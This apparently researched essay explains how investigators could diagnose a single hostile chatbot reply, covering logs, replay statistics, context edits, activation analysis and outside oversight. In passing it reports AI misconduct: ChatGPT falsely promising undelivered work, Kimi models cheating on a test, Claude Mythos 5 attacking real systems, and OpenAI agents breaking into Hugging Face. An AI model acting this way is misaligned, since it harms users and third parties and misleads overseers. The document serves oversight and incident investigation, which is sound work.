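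They also audited about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had listed in advance, and found none. They assumed they would notice a new kind if it appeared at least ten times. Allowing for chance in sampling, they could rule out new kinds that occurred more than about once in 35,000 replies. A new form of hostility that occurred once in 200,000 replies would have appeared only three or four times, so they might have missed it.

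A company can narrow the search by looking at how users react. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) had AI judges search past ChatGPT conversations for users whose mood worsened, then assess whether the chatbot's behaviour could have caused it. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of OpenAI's rules for model behaviour. In one, a user lost data because ChatGPT had supplied code that deleted entire spreadsheet rows. In another, ChatGPT promised for hours to deliver work it was not doing.

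A twofold increase helps when violations are fairly common, but it would barely help with a one-in-10-million event, which would still occur in only one in 5 million of the selected conversations. An insult should upset a user more reliably than a dull answer, so the increase might be much larger for outbursts, but Sheahan did not measure it. None of the post's seven examples involves the chatbot insulting its user.

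The method also works only if the user writes something after the outburst. Reddy seems not to have replied to Gemini's message, so his conversation would have shown a calm student asking homework questions and then stopping. Jianghan presumably kept writing after Yuanbao's first insult, since he received a second, and a search for worsening mood might have flagged his conversation before the second insult. To catch cases like Reddy's, the company would have to check the chatbot's replies directly, with a text filter or an activation monitor.

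User reports can fill some of the gap. Engineers can use a report like the one Reddy's sister sent to Google to find the full context. They could then search the logs for similar replies that nobody reported, which would give them a better estimate of the rate than press coverage can.

### What a discovered prompt proves about an old outburst

If Google searched for a prompt that made the 2024 version of Gemini tell a student to die, and found one, that would prove the model could write such a message in that context. Running the prompt repeatedly would show how often it did so. The result would also disprove any claim that only a hacker or an employee could have produced such text.

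Finding a prompt that makes Gemini encourage self-harm would not show what caused the message Reddy received. Searches have already found such encouragement in several open models, so a thorough search of Gemini would probably have succeeded whether the cause was the stray text, the topic of abuse or a server fault. Its success therefore wouldn't help to choose between these explanations. The prompt it found might also never occur in real use. Jones and colleagues warn that optimising prompts can find behaviour "too rare to ever come up in practice" and can also miss behaviour that does.

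The result would mean more if the prompt closely resembled Reddy's conversation. The search might try thousands of pasted quiz pages and find that nearly all the pages that led to abuse had a button label followed by blank lines, while matching pages without the label got polite answers. That would be a good reason to suspect "Listen". Google would still have to test the word in Reddy's own conversation, because a cue can have a strong effect on one page and none on another.

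A failed search is harder to interpret. There may be no particular context that raises the risk much, and the hostile message occurred by chance, or the search may have covered only single messages, used the wrong model version or lacked part of the hidden context.

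## How should a single outburst be investigated?

A search can turn up a prompt that makes a model abusive, but explaining the message one user received means starting from that user's conversation. A sensible investigation has six steps:

1. Confirm that the chatbot produced the message.
2. Preserve the full context, the settings and the exact version of the model.
3. Replay the unchanged context many times.
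4. Change parts of the context and replay it again.
5. Inspect the activations.
6. Look for a source in training.

Confirming and preserving come first because logs expire and companies replace their models. The later steps are roughly in order of increasing effort, and each makes the next more useful. Replaying shows whether the reply recurs often enough for engineers to measure the effect of an edit. The edits show which words to examine in the activations. They also narrow the search of the training data, which would otherwise return every insult in it.

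### Securing the record

A conversation identifier is better evidence than a screenshot. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) notes that OpenAI's users can include one in a complaint, which lets the company find the matching logs. It helps to report a hostile reply quickly and keep the chat, because logs may be deleted. In 2025 Anthropic stored conversations for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Those policies govern what users do, so a conversation in which the user did nothing wrong might not be kept for the longer period. Some business customers have agreements under which the developer stores nothing by default, so an outburst there could leave no record.

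Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep complete logs for an initial period and extend it when an incident needs investigation. For an outburst, the useful records and the people who can get them are roughly these:

| Record | User | Outside researcher | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible conversation | Yes | If the user shares it | Yes, until the logs expire |
| System prompt, memories, retrieved text | Some memories and links | Rarely | Yes, if logged |
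| Model version, temperature, top-p, random seed | Sometimes the model's name | Published defaults | Yes, if logged |
| Token probabilities | No | Mainly for open models | Yes, saved or recomputed |
| Filter scores | No | No | Yes, if logged |
| Server identity and log of software changes | No | No | Yes |
| Weights and activations | No | Open models only | Yes, if it kept the model |
| Training data | No | Rarely | Yes |

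Having access to an open model only partly helps outsiders investigate an outburst. DeepSeek's R1 may have written Yuanbao's insults, and anyone can download R1, but only Tencent knows what system prompt and settings Yuanbao used.

Although the company can recompute token probabilities later, it helps to save the original values too, because comparing the two can reveal a software fault. Suppose the saved probability of the first hostile token is 0.4, but a healthy copy of the model gives it 0.0001. Rounding doesn't normally cause such a large gap, so either the original computation went wrong or the replay lacks part of the context. If both values are 0.002, the computation was probably sound and the token was an unlucky draw.

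A dated log of changes can shorten the search for a cause. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up a political claim about South Africa in unrelated conversations, and xAI traced this to a change in the system prompt. Investigators could find such a change in the log almost immediately. A log helps less when several changes act together. OpenAI thought its April 2025 update to GPT-4o might have made the model overly flattering by combining changes that had each looked beneficial alone.

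### What 300 replays can show

Suppose engineers have two hypotheses about a hostile reply. Either something in the context made such a reply 1% likely, or it was a one-in-a-million event. To test these, they return to the point in the conversation just before the hostile reply and have the model write a new reply 300 times. They count any hostile reply, whatever its wording.

If the first hypothesis is true, the chance of at least one hostile reply is

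$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 0.95.$$

Now suppose that all 300 replies are polite. That result has a probability of about 0.049 under the first hypothesis and 0.9997 under the second, so the evidence favours the second by

$$\frac{(1-10^{-6})^{300}}{(1-0.01)^{300}} \approx \frac{0.9997}{0.049} \approx 20 \text{ to } 1.$$

An engineer who had thought the 1% hypothesis four times as likely as the other should now think the other about five times as likely. Even one hostile reply in 300 would be far stronger evidence, favouring the 1% hypothesis by about 500 to 1.

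The 20-to-1 figure applies only to these two hypotheses. If the context had made a hostile reply 0.1% likely, 300 polite replies would be unsurprising, and they would favour the one-in-a-million event by only 1.35 to 1. The engineers would need about 3,000 replays to reach 20 to 1.

The calculation also assumes that the engineers are replaying the same model on the same context. If the company has updated the model, or the replay lacks a memory or a retrieved page that caused the outburst, 300 polite replies may only show that the cause is gone. Suppose there is a chance $s$ that the replay is faithful, and that an unfaithful one never produces hostility. The probability of 300 polite replies under the 1% hypothesis is then

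$$0.049\,s + (1-s).$$

At $s = 0.5$ this is about 0.52, so the evidence favours the one-in-a-million event by less than 2 to 1. More replays barely help, because the ratio can't exceed $1/(1-s)$, which is 2 here. The engineers would do better to spend their time recovering the original set-up.

Investigators can partly check the set-up using the polite replies in the log, of which Reddy's conversation has 19. If the model and context are right, every token in those replies should survive truncation at the original settings. The tokens should also be about as probable, on average, as those in replies the model writes now. If many of them have unusually low probabilities, something in the set-up has changed. The check could still miss hidden text that affected only the last reply.

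### Changing the context

If the hostile reply recurs, the next step is to find out what it depends on. Engineers can remove parts of the prompt by hand or use prompt-counterfactual explanations to search for the smallest removal that stops the behaviour. In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Singh, Kroiz and colleagues practised diagnosing odd behaviour in several large models. They found that edits were by far the best way to check a hypothesis, but also found several ways an edit can mislead.

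A strong cause can hide a weaker one. The researchers asked Kimi K2.5, an open model, to improve a company's email to investors. The files revealed that the company's main client was using its product for mass surveillance in Myanmar, and the model exposed this in 65% of runs. Moving the company to Sweden lowered the figure only to 59%. After the researchers had removed other reasons for concern, the same change lowered it from 19% to 3%, which suggests that those reasons had hidden the country's effect. In Reddy's conversation, removing the stray text could likewise seem to make little difference until the engineers had also removed the questions about abuse.

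An edit to a prompt can also introduce a new influence on the model. Another Kimi model often cheated in a number-guessing test by looking through the files. When the researchers presented the test as a casual game, cheating fell from 76.8% to 56.5%. But the model also began to treat the task as a puzzle with a hidden trick, which probably made cheating more likely, so the fall may understate the effect of the test setting. Even deleting "Listen" from Reddy's message would also change the layout, so engineers would want one version that kept the blank lines.

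An edit's position in the context can matter as much as its content. Anthropic tested this while investigating how its models had attacked real systems during security exercises. In replays of the most serious incident, a reminder to stay within the task stopped Claude Mythos 5 in 90% of runs when it came last in the context, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. A line that sets off hostility at the end of a quiz page might therefore have little effect near the beginning of a conversation.

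Asking the chatbot to explain itself is a poor substitute for these tests. When Singh and colleagues had Kimi K2.5 justify its edits to the email, it mentioned protecting investors more often than ethics (97% against 84%), although removing the ethical concerns had by far the largest effect. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 admitted possible real-world harm in 13% of its answers, but in 27% when the question was described as a private note. Investigators can still get ideas for tests from a model's account of its motives, or from the reasoning some models write before they answer.

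In its first public account of the attacks, in July 2026, Anthropic said that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. After replaying edited transcripts and examining activations, the company concluded that Claude had been too ready to explain away evidence that the targets were real. It now says it should not have made such strong claims based on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs. Tencent explained Yuanbao's January insult within a day, which was enough time to check who wrote it but probably not to find out why.

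### Activations and training

Engineers can use the edits that remove the hostility to decide where to look inside the model. They can apply SAE latent attribution at the words that mattered and check whether the model had left its assistant persona before the first hostile token. Then they can intervene on the patterns they find and replay the conversation again. Without the edits, they would have to search thousands of tokens and might find patterns unrelated to the outburst.

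Training should be investigated last because searching it takes the most resources and is the least likely to give a clear answer. Anthropic searched training data going back to the Claude 4 models for the source of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and found no single root cause, but it did find that more alignment training reduced the problem. A company can therefore sometimes reduce a fault without knowing its cause, though it then has less reason to expect the fix to hold in unfamiliar contexts.

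### Telling the explanations apart

Each explanation predicts a different set of results. These are tendencies rather than strict rules:

| Explanation | Does the reply recur on replay? | Does a small edit remove it? | What do token probabilities show? | Did other users see faults then? | Do internal signals change before the first hostile word? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | Almost never | Too rare to tell | One or a few unlikely choices, then likely text | No | No |
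| Software fault | Only if engineers recreate the fault | Usually not | Saved values differ from a healthy model's | Yes, often on the same servers | Not on a healthy copy |
| Overlooked context | Often | Yes, if it removes the responsible text | A hostile opening is fairly likely | Only if they had the same text | Probably, after that text |
| Persona drift | Often, with the full history | Sometimes, by resetting the conversation | Hostility becomes likelier over several turns | No | Yes, away from the assistant |
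| Repeated correction | Often, with the full history | Yes, if neutral messages replace the rejections | Hostility becomes likelier with each rejection | No | Probably, toward frustration or anger |
| Cue learned in training | Often, if the cue is present | Yes, if it removes the cue | A hostile opening is likely only after the cue | Only if they used the cue | Yes, after the cue |

If an outburst does not recur, that is equally consistent with chance, a software fault and an incomplete record. Token probabilities and server logs can help distinguish these explanations. Chance looks likely if the saved probabilities match those of a correctly working model and the first hostile token had a probability of 0.0005. If 40 other users on the same server complained in the same hour, a software fault looks likely.

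Overlooked context and a learned cue have nearly the same entries in the table, because a cue is part of the context. They can be distinguished by pasting the suspected text into unrelated conversations. Suppose, as an invented example, that the model gives 30 hostile replies in 300 runs of Reddy's conversation, and none once the stray quiz text is removed. If the model also turns hostile in 20 of 300 chats about cooking when the same text is added, it has probably learned a cue, but if it turns hostile in none of them, it probably hasn't.

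The results may also point to two causes, such as an unlucky token followed by a change of persona. A full explanation would then include both.

### Who can check a company's account?

Today, investigating an ordinary outburst is mostly left to the company behind the assistant. Public databases cover many incidents but give little detail about each. AI Incident Database's *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* shows incident numbers close to 1,700. Ezell and colleagues point out that such databases don't contain activity logs or system details. In one case, the AI Incident Database's method of classifying causes attributed a chatbot's offensive remarks about minorities to "distributional bias", a broad category that doesn't identify which training data or feedback was responsible.

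Incident-reporting rules could supply more detail, but they are aimed at more serious events. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, and a draft of the accompanying code of practice asked for a root-cause analysis. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on advanced AI that include incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A death after a chatbot urged a user to kill themselves might well count as serious, but an insult about a sticker button almost certainly wouldn't. In October 2026 a new US federal task force announced that AI companies must report incidents immediately, but this followed misuse of government systems, not abuse of users.

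The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* identifies another weakness: Europe's reporting duties begin only when a company knows about an incident. A company that never searches its logs for hostile replies may therefore have nothing to report. Anthropic's first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it missed some relevant transcripts. The company didn't find a fourth incident, from January 2026, until August of that year. It then scanned 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

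Outside investigators have recently gained some access to AI companies. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research examined about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' raw reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) says that three investigators worked at OpenAI for a total of six days, and that the quality of OpenAI's own investigation was outside the scope of their agreement. They could establish much of what the agents did, but could not check everything in OpenAI's account.

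In November 2026 OpenAI announced a broader programme of embedded assessors from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, so its skills are the closest to what an activation analysis would need, but *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its staff can read raw reasoning and ask for more access, which OpenAI can refuse. OpenAI can also request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

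*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (NPR, 2026) reports critics' view that the programme falls far short of the "employee level" access OpenAI's chief executive had promised. Its scope is the larger problem for investigating outbursts, because the first assessments concentrate on models in training and internal use, and none of the announced projects is about users' complaints. The programme also gives nobody access to Google's or Tencent's logs. Transluce investigates incidents involving AI agents, but it works from their activity on the public internet, so it would not be able to examine a private homework chat.

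The US Federal Trade Commission can legally compel companies to hand over documents. It sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands for documents on 14 October 2026, each over 50 pages long, according to Curi (2026) in *Scoop*. The demands cover safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The agency confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Because it can act against unfair or deceptive practices, it might have grounds to act if a company called an outburst isolated while its logs contained hundreds like it. But the agency is investigating possible harm to consumers, and may never need to know why a model chose a particular word. Any documents it obtains may also stay confidential unless the matter reaches court.

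### Privacy, secrecy and disclosure

Companies have good reasons not to publish everything. A full log may reveal a user's health problems, private code or stored memories. Looking for similar outbursts means searching the conversations of people who never complained. Ezell and colleagues suggest redacted logs in ordinary incident reports, with fuller records available to investigators when a case justifies it. The affected user could also release the conversation, as Reddy's family did, though this wouldn't cover other users' chats.

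Secrecy about the system is harder to assess from outside. Publishing a system prompt or filter threshold may help people get around the safeguards, and publishing a trigger lets anyone reproduce the abuse, so there is reason to fix the fault before disclosing it. But secrecy can also hide that an investigation was superficial or never took place. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a partial remedy, an agreement with OpenAI that lets Apollo explain publicly what limited its work. Readers can then at least tell whether Apollo looked for a problem and found none, or was unable to look.

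A company could publish much of what outsiders need without revealing private messages or valuable secrets. It could state how many times it replayed the conversation, whether it used the original model and full context, and how many replies were hostile. It could also say whether any edit removed the hostility, whether the sampling settings allowed every token in the hostile reply, and whether similar replies clustered on certain servers. Google could have published these results for the Gemini message without exposing anything about Reddy, whose side of the conversation was already public.
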